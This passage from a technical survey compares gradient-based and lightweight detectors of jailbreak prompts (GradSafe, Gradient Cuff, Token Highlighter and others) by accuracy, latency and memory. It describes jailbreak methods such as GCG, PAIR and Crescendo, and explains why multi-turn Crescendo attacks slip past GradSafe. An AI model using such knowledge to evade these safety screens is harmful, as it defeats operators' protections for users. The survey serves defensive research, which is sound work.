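rate for "Sure" = *p*(Sure) − 1, and rate for any other token *i* = *p*(*i*)

Suppose that after a harmful prompt the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "Here" 0.08 and "Sure" 0.02. With "Sure" as the target word, the gradients of the loss with respect to the three logits are 0.90, 0.08 and −0.98, so the loss falls fastest mainly by lowering the logit for "Sorry" and raising the one for "Sure". A model trained to refuse puts much of its probability on the same few words after most harmful prompts, so the logits need to change in a similar way whether the prompt is about bombs or fraud. After harmless prompts, the likely first words vary more from question to question.

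The backward pass then combines these rates with the hidden states of each prompt, so the gradients of two harmful prompts match only partly. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that making a model comply with any harmful request means disrupting its safety training, and that this disruption affects the same "safety-critical" parameters each time.

### How GradSafe compares gradients

The full gradient of Llama-2-7B has about 7 billion entries, arranged in matrices like the parameters. GradSafe cuts each matrix into rows and also into columns, which gives 2,498,560 slices. It then uses four reference prompts to choose which slices to keep. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other uses a jailbreak template to ask for a pornographic story. The safe prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

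The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two slices that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The preparation has four steps:

1. Pair each reference prompt with "Sure" and compute the gradient.
2. Average the two unsafe gradients, slice by slice, to get the unsafe reference.
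3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each prompt's slices and the reference.
4. Subtract the safe prompts' average similarity from the unsafe prompts' average, and keep the slice if the gap is greater than 1.

GradSafe screens a new prompt by comparing its gradient with the unsafe reference on each kept slice, then averaging the similarities. The invented example below has three slices of two numbers each.

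| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (2, −1) and (1, −2) |
| Unsafe reference | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Safe prompts | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | (−1, 0) and (1, −1) | (−1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Average similarity, unsafe prompts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Average similarity, safe prompts | 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.71 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
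| Kept? | No | Yes | Yes |
| New prompt | not used | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Similarity to the reference | not used | 0.71 | 0 |

GradSafe ignores slice 1 because all four prompts look alike there. The new prompt's score is the average over the other two slices, (0.71 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so GradSafe flags the prompt.

No similarity can exceed 1, so a gap greater than 1 means that the safe prompts' average similarity to the unsafe reference is negative. In Llama-2-7B, 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass this test, about 200,000 slices in total. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead of only these slices, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

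### How well GradSafe worked

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat and XSTest without training it on either. They also asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 directly whether each prompt was safe.

| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe on Llama-2-7B | 0.755 | 0.936 | 70.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.604 | 0.779 | 24.6 | 57.7 |
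| GPT-4, asked directly | not available | not available | 60.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2, asked directly | not available | not available | 37.3 | 67.2 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the method. GradSafe uses the same Llama 2 model, which flagged 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts when asked in words, but also flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. The model's gradients therefore separate safe and unsafe prompts much better than its written answers do.

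GradSafe often flags safe prompts that contain alarming words. Judging from its precision and recall on XSTest, it flagged about 32 of the 250 safe prompts, or 13%. On ToxicChat, it flagged about 1.7% of the non-toxic prompts and missed a third of the toxic ones.

A trained variant, GradSafe-Adapt, feeds the similarities at the kept slices into a logistic regression instead of averaging them. Trained on ToxicChat, it raised AUPRC on that dataset's test set from 0.755 to 0.816. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as a Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. F1 rose much less than AUPRC, from 0.707 to 0.725, because a drop in precision from 75.3% to 62.0% offset most of the gain in recall from 66.7% to 87.2%.

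The choice of unsafe reference prompts also affects the result. Xie and colleagues drew prompts at random from a pool of ten and repeated each test ten times on XSTest. AUPRC averaged 0.911 (standard deviation 0.042) with two unsafe prompts and 0.928 (standard deviation 0.022) with five. Using all ten gave 0.932. The published pair gave 0.936, so a developer who picks another pair should expect a somewhat lower score. Changing the safe prompts had little effect.

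Two unsafe prompts are a weak basis for choosing slices because each prompt's slice is compared with an average that includes it. Even two perpendicular slices of equal length each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average, so unrelated slices can appear similar. Adding unsafe prompts makes this less likely.

### Why gradient detectors depend on refusal training

If GradSafe works because harmful prompts lead to the same refusals, it should fail on a model that has not learned to refuse. Xie and colleagues tested this with the version of Llama-2-7B trained only to predict text. AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random scores.

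Pairing prompts with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure" worked almost as well, with an AUPRC of 0.914, while "I" reached only 0.687. The proposed explanation is that an explicit acceptance or refusal engages the safety-critical parameters and a neutral word doesn't.

However, Llama 2 rarely opens an answer with "I" except to refuse, so the word is not really neutral for this model. Another possible explanation is that the gradients for "I" are too erratic to compare after harmful prompts. The formula for the rates makes them all close to zero when the model is already almost certain of the paired answer, and their direction then depends on small differences between unlikely words.

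GradSafe could compute its gradients on a separate model instead of the chat model, as long as that model reliably refuses harmful prompts and the operator has its parameters. The operator would then have to run a full forward pass through the second model as well as the backward pass.

### Gradient Cuff: estimating a gradient from refusals

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures how much a small change to the prompt affects the model's tendency to refuse, and it needs no backward pass. A jailbreak often depends on exact wording, so a little noise may be enough to make the model refuse again.

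The detector starts from a quantity called the refusal loss. Despite the name, it is high when the model tends to answer:

refusal loss *φ*(*x*) = 1 − probability that the model refuses prompt *x*

The software can't measure this probability directly, so it samples *N* answers and checks each for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If *R* answers contain such a phrase, the estimate is *f*(*x*) = 1 − *R*/*N*. With 3 refusals in 10 answers, *f*(*x*) is 0.7.

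Backpropagation can't pass through random sampling and a search for phrases, so Gradient Cuff estimates the gradient by trial. It draws a random vector *u*, multiplies it by a small number *μ*, and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It then samples *N* more answers and compares the refusal rates. After doing this for *P* random vectors, it combines the results:

*g*(*x*) = (1/*P*) × sum over *i* of [(*f*(*x* + *μuᵢ*) − *f*(*x*)) / *μ*] × *uᵢ*

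(The paper omits the factor 1/*P* from its formula, but the gradient sizes it reports fit this version.) The length of *g*(*x*) is large when small changes to the prompt strongly affect refusals.

The screen applies two rules in order:

1. If *f*(*x*) is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time, reject the prompt.
2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient and reject the prompt if its length is above a threshold *t*.

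The developer uses a sample of harmless prompts to set *t* so that the two rules together reject at most a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

For example, take *N* = *P* = 10 and *μ* = 0.02, the settings in the main tests. Suppose Llama-2-7B refuses a jailbreak 3 times out of 10, but refuses each of its ten altered versions 8 times out of 10. The original prompt has a refusal loss of 0.7, so it passes the first rule. Each altered version has a refusal loss of 0.2, which differs from the original's by 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, a random vector has 4,096 numbers and a length of about 64, which makes the estimated gradient's length about 500. The model's threshold is 429, so the screen rejects the prompt. A harmless question that the model answers every time, with or without noise, has an estimated gradient of zero.

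Real jailbreaks can be even more fragile. For at least half of the GCG prompts tested on Llama-2-7B, the gradient's length was about 1,013, which is its value when every altered version of the prompt switches the model completely between never refusing and always refusing.

The cost comes from the number of answers. The original prompt needs *N* of them, and each of the *P* altered versions needs *N* more:

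total = *N* + *N* × *P* = *N*(*P* + 1) = 10 × 11 = 110

A prompt rejected by the first rule needs only 10 answers. Harmless prompts normally pass that rule, so they account for nearly all of the extra computation. Processing the answers together reduces the delay to about eleven times that of an ordinary answer. If less computation is available, adding random vectors (*P*) improves detection more than adding answers per version (*N*). When Hu, Chen and Ho went from 10 to 40 answers, detection rose by 13.7 percentage points if they increased *P* and by 2.6 points if they increased *N*.

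### What the second rule adds

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, each disguised by six methods. The methods were GCG, AutoDAN, Base64, translation, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR and TAP, one language model rewrites the prompt until it works on another. The harmless prompts were 100 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

| Version | Llama-2-7B, true positives | Llama-2-7B, false positives | Vicuna-7B, true positives | Vicuna-7B, false positives |
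|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both rules, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both rules, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient helps, especially on Vicuna, where jailbreaks usually get an answer, so counting refusals is of little use. At the 1% target, it catches another 24% of the attacks on Vicuna with almost no extra false alarms.

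These true positive rates overstate what the screen catches because they also count prompts that passed the screen but that the chat model then refused. Vicuna on its own refused 23.3% of the attacks, so the first rule raised the total by only 6 points and both rules together by 51.

The averages also hide differences between attacks. On Vicuna, the total refusal rate was 100% for Base64 and 89.2% for GCG but only 49.2% for AutoDAN, which produces readable text. On Llama-2-7B, the lowest rate was 77.0%, for PAIR. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, had total refusal rates of 76.0% with Llama-2-7B and 77.3% with Vicuna, at a false positive rate of 4.0%. It did slightly better than Gradient Cuff on Vicuna and needs only one pass.

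Counting refusal phrases overstates how often attacks succeed, because an answer without one can still be useless. By this count, 76.7% of the attacks on unprotected Vicuna succeeded, compared with 46.4% when GPT-4 judged the answers. Gradient Cuff reduced the rate judged by GPT-4 to 13.0%.

Like GradSafe, Gradient Cuff needs a model that has learned to refuse. A model that never refuses has a refusal loss of 1 for every prompt and altered version, so its gradient is always zero. But the model doesn't have to refuse the original jailbreak, as long as it refuses slightly altered versions. Qwen2-7B refused 3% of Base64 prompts on its own and 100% with Gradient Cuff, while Gemma-7B went from 1% to 66%.

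### Token Highlighter: weakening the words that matter most

The same three researchers also used gradients to find which words in a prompt make a jailbreak work. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, pair the prompt with the answer *y* = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and compute an affirmation loss:

affirmation loss = −ln *p*(*y* | prompt)

The backward pass runs all the way to the token embeddings, while the parameters stay fixed. Each token gets its own gradient, and the length of that gradient is the token's influence:

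influence of token *j* = ‖rate of change of the affirmation loss with the embedding of token *j*‖

A token has high influence if a small change to it would strongly affect how likely the model is to give an affirmative response. Token Highlighter selects the most influential tokens, up to a fixed share *α* of the prompt, and multiplies their embeddings by a number *β* between 0 and 1. The chat model then answers this weakened prompt. For a prompt of 40 tokens, with *α* = 0.25 and *β* = 0.5, Token Highlighter would halve the embeddings of ten tokens.

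This method keeps more of the prompt's meaning than deleting words, which Hu, Chen and Ho say considerably worsens answers to harmless questions. It also needs far less computation than Gradient Cuff, since it adds one forward and one backward pass instead of up to 110 answers. They tested it on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B against six attacks and report that it reduced successful jailbreaks while keeping answers to AlpacaEval questions competitive.

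Token Highlighter never labels a prompt as harmful, so it isn't really a prompt screen. It weakens the same share of tokens (*α*) in every prompt, including harmless ones, and relies on the chat model to refuse once the jailbreak has lost its force. A larger *α* therefore lowers both the success rate of attacks and the quality of answers, as Hu, Chen and Ho report on their project page.

The highlighted words can also help a person understand why a prompt worked. IBM offers the method for this purpose in its *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same influence score to retrieved documents to find false answers that an attacker has planted in them.

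### Successors to GradSafe

GradSafe is still the usual starting point for research on gradient-based prompt detectors, and *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) uses it as the example of one. Newer designs keep the answer "Sure" but process the resulting gradient differently.

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the four reference prompts with a trained classifier. It takes the gradients from the last five layers and, for each neuron, sets the 200 largest entries to one and the rest to zero. A clustering method then replaces the pattern's many rows with 20 typical ones, and a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, labels the result.

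On Llama-2-7B, SafeQuant reached an F1 of 85 on ToxicChat, compared with 71 for GradSafe. On XSTest, GradSafe scored 90 and SafeQuant 85. The ToxicChat comparison is uneven because GradSafe didn't use the dataset's thousands of training prompts. But SafeQuant also scored well above GradSafe-Adapt, which did train on ToxicChat and reached 72.5. A version of SafeQuant that kept the values of 200 randomly chosen entries per neuron still scored 76, so much of the useful information seems to be spread widely through the gradient. SafeQuant also did better than GradSafe and Gradient Cuff on jailbreaks against Llama 3.

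*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (GCD; Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) stayed closer to GradSafe. GCD computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry", and compares each with a reference made from ten unsafe prompts. It flags a prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. It then starts the answer to every flagged prompt with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue.

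The paper's headline result is 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but this applies only to XSTest. The published false positive figures also divide the false alarms by all prompts, including harmful ones. These are the usual rates, recalculated from precision and recall:

| | GradSafe | GCD |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, true positives | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| XSTest, false positives | 12.8% | 6.0% |
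| ToxicChat, true positives | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| ToxicChat, false positives | 1.7% | 2.7% |

On ToxicChat, false alarms rose from about 79 to 129. A rule that requires two conditions can't flag more prompts than either condition alone, so the additional flags must come from different thresholds or reference prompts rather than from the second answer. The paper also describes choosing the thresholds on the 20 reference prompts, but bases the choice on curves from ToxicChat and XSTest. If the test prompts determined the thresholds, the results are too favourable.

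GCD shows that the approach can work on newer models. On XSTest, its F1 was 91.0 with Llama-3.2-3B and between 82.8 and 89.4 with three sizes of Qwen3. It did worse on the real user prompts in ToxicChat. The results for these models are consistent with a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them toxic, and imply false positive rates of about 12% with Llama-3.2-3B and 19% to 24% with Qwen3.

### GradSafe on whole conversations

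An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) tested GradSafe on such attacks in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, working with Minghong Fang, one of GradSafe's creators. They scored each user message alone, groups of consecutive messages, or the whole conversation joined together. When a conversation had several scores, they used the highest.

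GradSafe's measured performance depends heavily on the harmless examples used to test it. With groups of three messages, GradSafe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.98 in distinguishing 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 harmless ones written by a language model. When Sheta and Masoudi replaced the model-written conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the model-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

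Part of this drop may be due to labelling. WildChat contains some jailbreak templates and safety tests, which the study counted as harmless, so some of the false alarms may have been correct detections. The artificial conversations were also shorter and more polished than the attacks, which made the two unusually easy to tell apart.

All results below are AUROC scores on the real conversations. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful goal.

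| Attack and chat model | Single messages | Groups of three | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.738 |
| Crescendo, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| Written by people, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

On Llama, adding context made detection worse, probably because harmless messages contribute their own gradients and turn the total gradient away from the unsafe reference. Even the best setting caught only 50.8% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

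Successful Crescendo attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary conversations when GradSafe combined messages. The attacks' wording is usually calm and formal, and the harmful content appears in the model's answers, which GradSafe does not process. Real users often write emotionally or about sensitive subjects. Crescendo was not designed to evade GradSafe, so an attacker can cause this failure without special knowledge.

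The near-chance results on Qwen2.5 are harder to explain. Sheta and Masoudi built a new reference and selected new slices for this model rather than reusing the Llama settings. GCD's results on Qwen3 suggest that gradient detection can work in the Qwen family, at least on short prompts. Refusal training may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a useful gradient.

Sheta and Masoudi also tried three simple fixes: subtracting the effect of the surrounding context, removing directions typical of harmless conversations, and building the reference from conversations instead of single prompts. All three gave lower AUROCs than the plain method.

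### The same method for hallucinations

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses similar gradients to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. The method pairs the question with "Sure" or "Unfortunately", computes the gradient in each layer, and compares it with average gradients for questions the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small neural network turns the similarities into a prediction.

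Across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, Grad Detect distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy. It predicted whether the model would answer at all much more accurately, at 94% to 99.5%. This fits the explanation for GradSafe, because paired answers such as "Sure" and "Unfortunately" are closely tied to accepting or declining and only loosely tied to being correct.

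Grad Detect also did better than a hidden-state probe. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the probe. However, the probe used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients contain more information than hidden states. Limiting Grad Detect to the last five layers lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point and reduced the total computing time from 2 to 1.5 times that of an ordinary answer.

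## Computing cost, latency and memory

A linear probe adds a few thousand arithmetic operations to the chat model's normal computation, while Gradient Cuff can require the model to generate 110 extra answers before it responds to the user.

### Operations for one prompt

A common estimate of computing cost counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token:

operations in a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

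A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a chat model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2 × 7 billion × 500, or 7 trillion, operations to process a 500-token prompt. A full backward pass takes about twice as many, because each layer has to compute gradients for both its inputs and its parameters. The two passes together take about 21 trillion operations.

| Screen | Calculation | Operations added |
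|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one hidden state | 2 × 4,096 | about 8,000 |
| Logit detector over 32,000 tokens | 2 × 32,000 | about 64,000 |
| Embedding detector with a 33-million-parameter encoder | 2 × 33 million × 500 | 33 billion |
| Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters | 2 × 0.6 billion × 500 | 600 billion |
| Guard model with 7 billion parameters | 2 × 7 billion × 500 | 7 trillion |
| SelfGrader, using the chat model as grader | 2 × 7 trillion | 14 trillion |
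| GradSafe | 7 trillion + 14 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Gradient Cuff, all 110 answers | see below | 231 to 924 trillion |

These figures assume the model uses every parameter for every token. They leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Those comparisons would add about 2% for a 500-token prompt in a model shaped like Llama 2, but they grow with the square of the prompt's length. The figures also leave out the fixed instructions that guard models and SelfGrader put before the user's text. Software can process these instructions once and reuse the result for later prompts.

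The range for Gradient Cuff assumes 100-token answers, which take 1.4 trillion operations each to generate. If the software reprocesses the prompt for each of the 110 answers, the total is 110 × 8.4 trillion, or 924 trillion operations. If it processes each of the 11 versions of the prompt only once, the total is 231 trillion.

GradSafe could in principle share the chat model's forward pass and save 7 trillion operations. The serving software would then have to keep the intermediate results of every layer, which it normally discards.

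The number of operations doesn't reliably predict how long a model takes. A GPU can process all 500 tokens of a prompt together, but the model has to write its answer one token at a time. For each one, the GPU must load all the parameters from its memory, about 14 GB for this model at two bytes per parameter. Writing 100 tokens therefore usually takes much longer than processing the prompt, even though it requires a fifth as many operations. This makes guard models that give a short verdict much faster than those that also explain it. In *RealGuard* (2026), an optional written explanation added 218 to 245 milliseconds, while guard models that wrote only labels took 29 to 68 milliseconds in total.

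With very small models, fixed overheads can add more latency than arithmetic. A GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need about 0.3 milliseconds for the 33 billion operations of a small encoder. But Reflex-Guard's encoder takes 35 of the screen's total 37.6 milliseconds, so slower hardware or software overhead must account for most of the encoder's time.

### Added computation and added waiting

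How long the user waits depends on when the screen runs. A blocking screen finishes before the chat model starts, so it adds its whole running time to the wait. A parallel screen runs at the same time as the chat model, and the software holds back the answer until the screen finishes. A probe or logit detector can reuse the chat model's first pass, which adds almost no delay.

Suppose the chat model needs 200 milliseconds to produce its first word. A 60-millisecond screen delays that word to 260 milliseconds if it blocks the model, but causes no delay if it runs in parallel. With a 500-millisecond screen, the first word appears after 700 milliseconds if the screen blocks the model and after 500 if it runs in parallel.

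The parallel arrangement wastes some computation, because the chat model starts answering prompts that the screen will reject. Blocking avoids this, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists the saving as an advantage of checking prompts early. The saving is small if harmful prompts are rare. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect blocking screen would prevent only 0.1% of the chat model's answers.

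*HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran several screens alongside the chat model, in a system that keeps prompts encrypted while the model processes them. None of the screens, including GradSafe, delayed the response, because the chat model took longer to generate its 200-token answer than any screen took to classify the prompt. However, running Llama Guard separately took about 140 GiB of memory on a second GPU. The test measured the time until the complete answer was ready. A service that streams its answer would have to hold back the first words until the screen finished, so the same screen could cause a noticeable delay.

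### Measured costs on Llama-3-8B

Zhang and colleagues measured the latency and GPU memory that different screens added to Llama-3-8B, using 48 GB Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs. Without a screen, the model took 0.86 seconds. The guard models in this table check only the prompt.

| Screen | Latency | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.20 s | 21.5 GB |
| Llama Guard | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
| SelfGrader | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB |
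| GradSafe | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB |
| WildGuard | 4.77 s | 22.7 GB |
| Prompt Guard | 10.28 s | 1.1 GB |
| GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |
| Token Highlighter | 27.78 s | 29.3 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB |

SelfGrader needs little extra memory because it uses the chat model, which is already loaded, as its grader. Using a separate grader would mean loading a second model. SelfGrader was slower than Llama Guard when the chat model was Qwen2.5-7B, taking 1.33 seconds compared with 0.36.

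The perplexity filter's memory use also depends on which model calculates perplexity. When Hu, Chen and Ho used the chat model itself, the filter added no measurable memory and only 0.03 seconds. The 21.5 GB in the table therefore comes from loading a separate model, which the method doesn't require.

GradSafe's memory use follows more directly from its design. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient alone takes 16 GB at two bytes per entry or 32 GB at four. The software must also store the reference gradient and the intermediate results for the backward pass. The total of 50.6 GB is more than a single test GPU can hold, even without the chat model. GradSafe also ran out of memory when run alongside each of the three other chat models for which Zhang and colleagues give costs. One of these was Qwen2.5-7B, which is smaller than Llama-3-8B, so the number of parameters can't be the only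 cause.

Token Highlighter's 27.78 seconds is harder to explain. It took more than eight times as long as GradSafe, yet it needs fewer operations for the example prompt, about 14 trillion compared with 21 trillion, because its backward pass can skip the parameter gradients. The measured time may include generating a long answer to the weakened prompt, or the software may be inefficient.

### Why Gradient Cuff takes 5 seconds in one test and 40 in another

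Hu, Chen and Ho reported a much shorter time for Gradient Cuff than Zhang and colleagues did. They say that with batching, which processes several answers together, making ten times as many queries increases the running time by only 1.3 times.

In the paper's appendix, one answer from Llama-2-7B took 0.42 seconds and ten took 0.97, which is 2.3 times as long. The reported figure of 1.3 is therefore the increase over the time for one answer, although the wording suggests it is the ratio. It covers only the ten answers for Gradient Cuff's first rule, and all 110 answers took about 4.7 seconds.

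Batching saves time because the GPU can load the parameters once and use them to generate the next token of many answers. It also takes more memory because the GPU must hold the intermediate results for all the answers at once. On Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff took 4.59 seconds and raised memory use from 26.1 to 42.4 GB on an 80 GB GPU.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Gradient Cuff took 39.76 seconds, nearly nine times as long as in the other test, but added only 1.8 GB of memory. This suggests that they generated answers in small batches or one at a time. At 0.42 seconds each, 110 answers generated one at a time would take about 46 seconds. The two tests also used different GPUs and chat models, and Gradient Cuff took up to 80.7 seconds with other models. For short answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, an operator with enough spare memory to run large batches should expect a delay closer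 to 5 seconds than 40, which is still too long for most chat services.

### Prompt Guard's 10 seconds

Prompt Guard almost certainly needs less time than the 10.28 seconds reported for it. It has about 86 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, so a 500-token prompt takes about 86 billion operations, roughly one eightieth of a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. *DeepContext* (2026) reports an average of 4 milliseconds for the second version of Prompt Guard, which is the same size.

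Long prompts can't explain the difference. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page recommends splitting a long prompt into 512-token pieces and scanning them in parallel. Even scanning them one after another, at 4 milliseconds each, would take 10 seconds only if the prompt had about 2,500 pieces, or more than a million tokens.

Prompt Guard runs separately from the chat model, but its reported latency ranged from 7.77 to 15.11 seconds depending on which chat model it was protecting. It was fastest with Qwen3.5-9B, the slowest of the four chat models, so the extra time isn't simply the time the chat model needs to answer. The software may have reloaded the classifier for each prompt or run it on a slow processor. The reported memory use is about right, since the classifier's roughly 280 million parameters, including the embeddings, take up 1.1 GB at four bytes each.

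*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, found no such delay. It also protected Llama-3-8B and drew on many of the same prompt collections, but used faster H800 GPUs. It measured extra delay as the response time with the screen minus the response time without it. On harmless prompts, Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and the perplexity filter added negligible delay, and most other screens added no more than about half a second. Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner were the slowest.

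By this measure, a screen can shorten the response time for attacks, because a blocked prompt gets a stock reply instead of a full answer. The same guard model took longer when it checked answers, since it had to wait for the chat model to finish.

The memory results in *SoK* agree better with the later test. Prompt Guard and Gradient Cuff added almost no memory use, GuardReasoner added the most, and GradSafe added more than several of the guard models. Wang and colleagues averaged each screen's scores for delay, memory, false positives and two measures of security. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through about 60% of the attack prompts, because its short delay and low memory use made up for its weak detection. An operator with a minimum standard for security should compare delay and memory use only among the screens that meet it.

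### Latency of current guard models

Recent latency measurements of guard models range from tens of milliseconds to more than a second. *DeepContext* gives average times per conversation turn, and *RealGuard* gives times for guards that generate about 15 tokens. *Opir* (2026) reports medians for inputs of 1,024 tokens. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) used a rented server with eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (Arora, 2025) describes a hands-on deployment.

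| Screen | Latency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder, 150 million parameters | 3.6 ms | *Do Encoders Suffice?* |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 4 ms | *DeepContext* |
| Opir-edge encoder | 9 ms | *Opir* |
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | 29 ms | *Opir* |
| Guard model, 1 billion | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 68 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 64 ms | *DeepContext* |
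| Qwen3Guard, hands-on deployment | 1,000–1,500 ms | Arora |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 98 ms | *Opir* |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 125 ms | *DeepContext* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 43 ms | *DeepContext* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 718–917 ms | *Do Encoders Suffice?* |

The two results for Llama Guard 4 differ by a factor of about 20, probably in large part because of older GPUs and less efficient serving software. The gap also affects cost estimates. The V100 server cost $22.03 an hour and processed 244.8 prompts per second with the Ettin encoder but only 1.31 with Llama Guard 4. A million prompts would therefore cost about $25 with Ettin and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. At 43 milliseconds per prompt, a server would process about 23 prompts per second even if it handled them one at a time, so a well-configured guard model should cost far less than $4,700 per million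 prompts.

The speed advantage of small encoders also depends on which guard model they are compared with. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard has up to 16.6 times lower latency than the larger guards Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma on one A100 GPU. In *Opir*'s test, GLiGuard was only 3.4 times as fast as Nemotron Safety Guard. *Opir* states that all four of its own encoders are at least ten times as fast as Nemotron, but the largest encoder takes 25.65 milliseconds, which makes it only 3.8 times as fast.

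Hosted services need a separate comparison because their times can include network delay. *DeepContext* lists 77 milliseconds for Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and 235 for Amazon's service. Artificial Analysis timed most guards on the machine that ran them, after 20 warm-up requests, but had to measure OpenAI's moderation service over the internet. It also sent one request at a time, so its results don't include queueing delays on a busy server.

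Some users may wait much longer than the average. Ahmed and colleagues report that the logistic regression version of Reflex-Guard had a median latency of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 milliseconds.

Guard models can be fast enough for production. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one required to answer 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds. It outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses stored results for the fixed part of its input. Between 5 and 50 requests per second, its median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of requests finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. At these speeds, a lightweight screen's main advantage over a guard model is that it needs less hardware. A cascade can also reduce the number of requests the guard has to process.

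### What each kind of screen needs

A screen also requires access and data. The table omits the harmless prompts that an operator should collect to set any screen's threshold.

| Screen | Access needed | Data needed | Extra passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding detector | Text of the prompt | Labelled prompts, usually thousands | One through a small encoder |
| Hidden-state probe | Chat model's hidden states | Labelled prompts, from dozens to thousands; new training for each chat model | None |
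| Logit detector: MULI | First-token scores for the whole vocabulary | Labelled prompts, from ten to thousands | None |
| Logit detector: FJD | Highest first-token probability | Labelled prompts to choose the temperature | None, but a short instruction lengthens the prompt |
| Logit detector: SelfGrader | Scores for number tokens, from the chat model or a separate grader | Graded example prompts; no training | Two forward passes, including the instructions |
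| Gradient detector: GradSafe | Parameters and gradients of a model that refuses harmful prompts | Two unsafe and two safe prompts | One forward and one backward |
| Gradient detector: Gradient Cuff | Ability to alter token embeddings and sample answers | Harmless prompts for the threshold only | Up to 110 complete answers |
| Guard model | Text of the prompt | Thousands to over a million labelled examples, usually collected by the developer | One through a second language model, plus a short verdict |

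## Accuracy on shared test sets and on unfamiliar prompts

ToxicChat is the closest thing to a common test for lightweight screens. On its test prompts, the logit detector MULI has an AUPRC of 0.913 and the gradient detector GradSafe has 0.755, both with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The gap is hard to interpret because the two papers set up the test differently and only MULI was trained on ToxicChat.

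### ToxicChat scores from different papers

Both papers also tested Llama Guard. Hu and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.701, while Xie and colleagues report 0.635. For OpenAI's moderation service, they report 0.631 and 0.604 respectively. The same detector's score can therefore differ by almost 0.07 between papers, which is about 40% of the gap between MULI and GradSafe.

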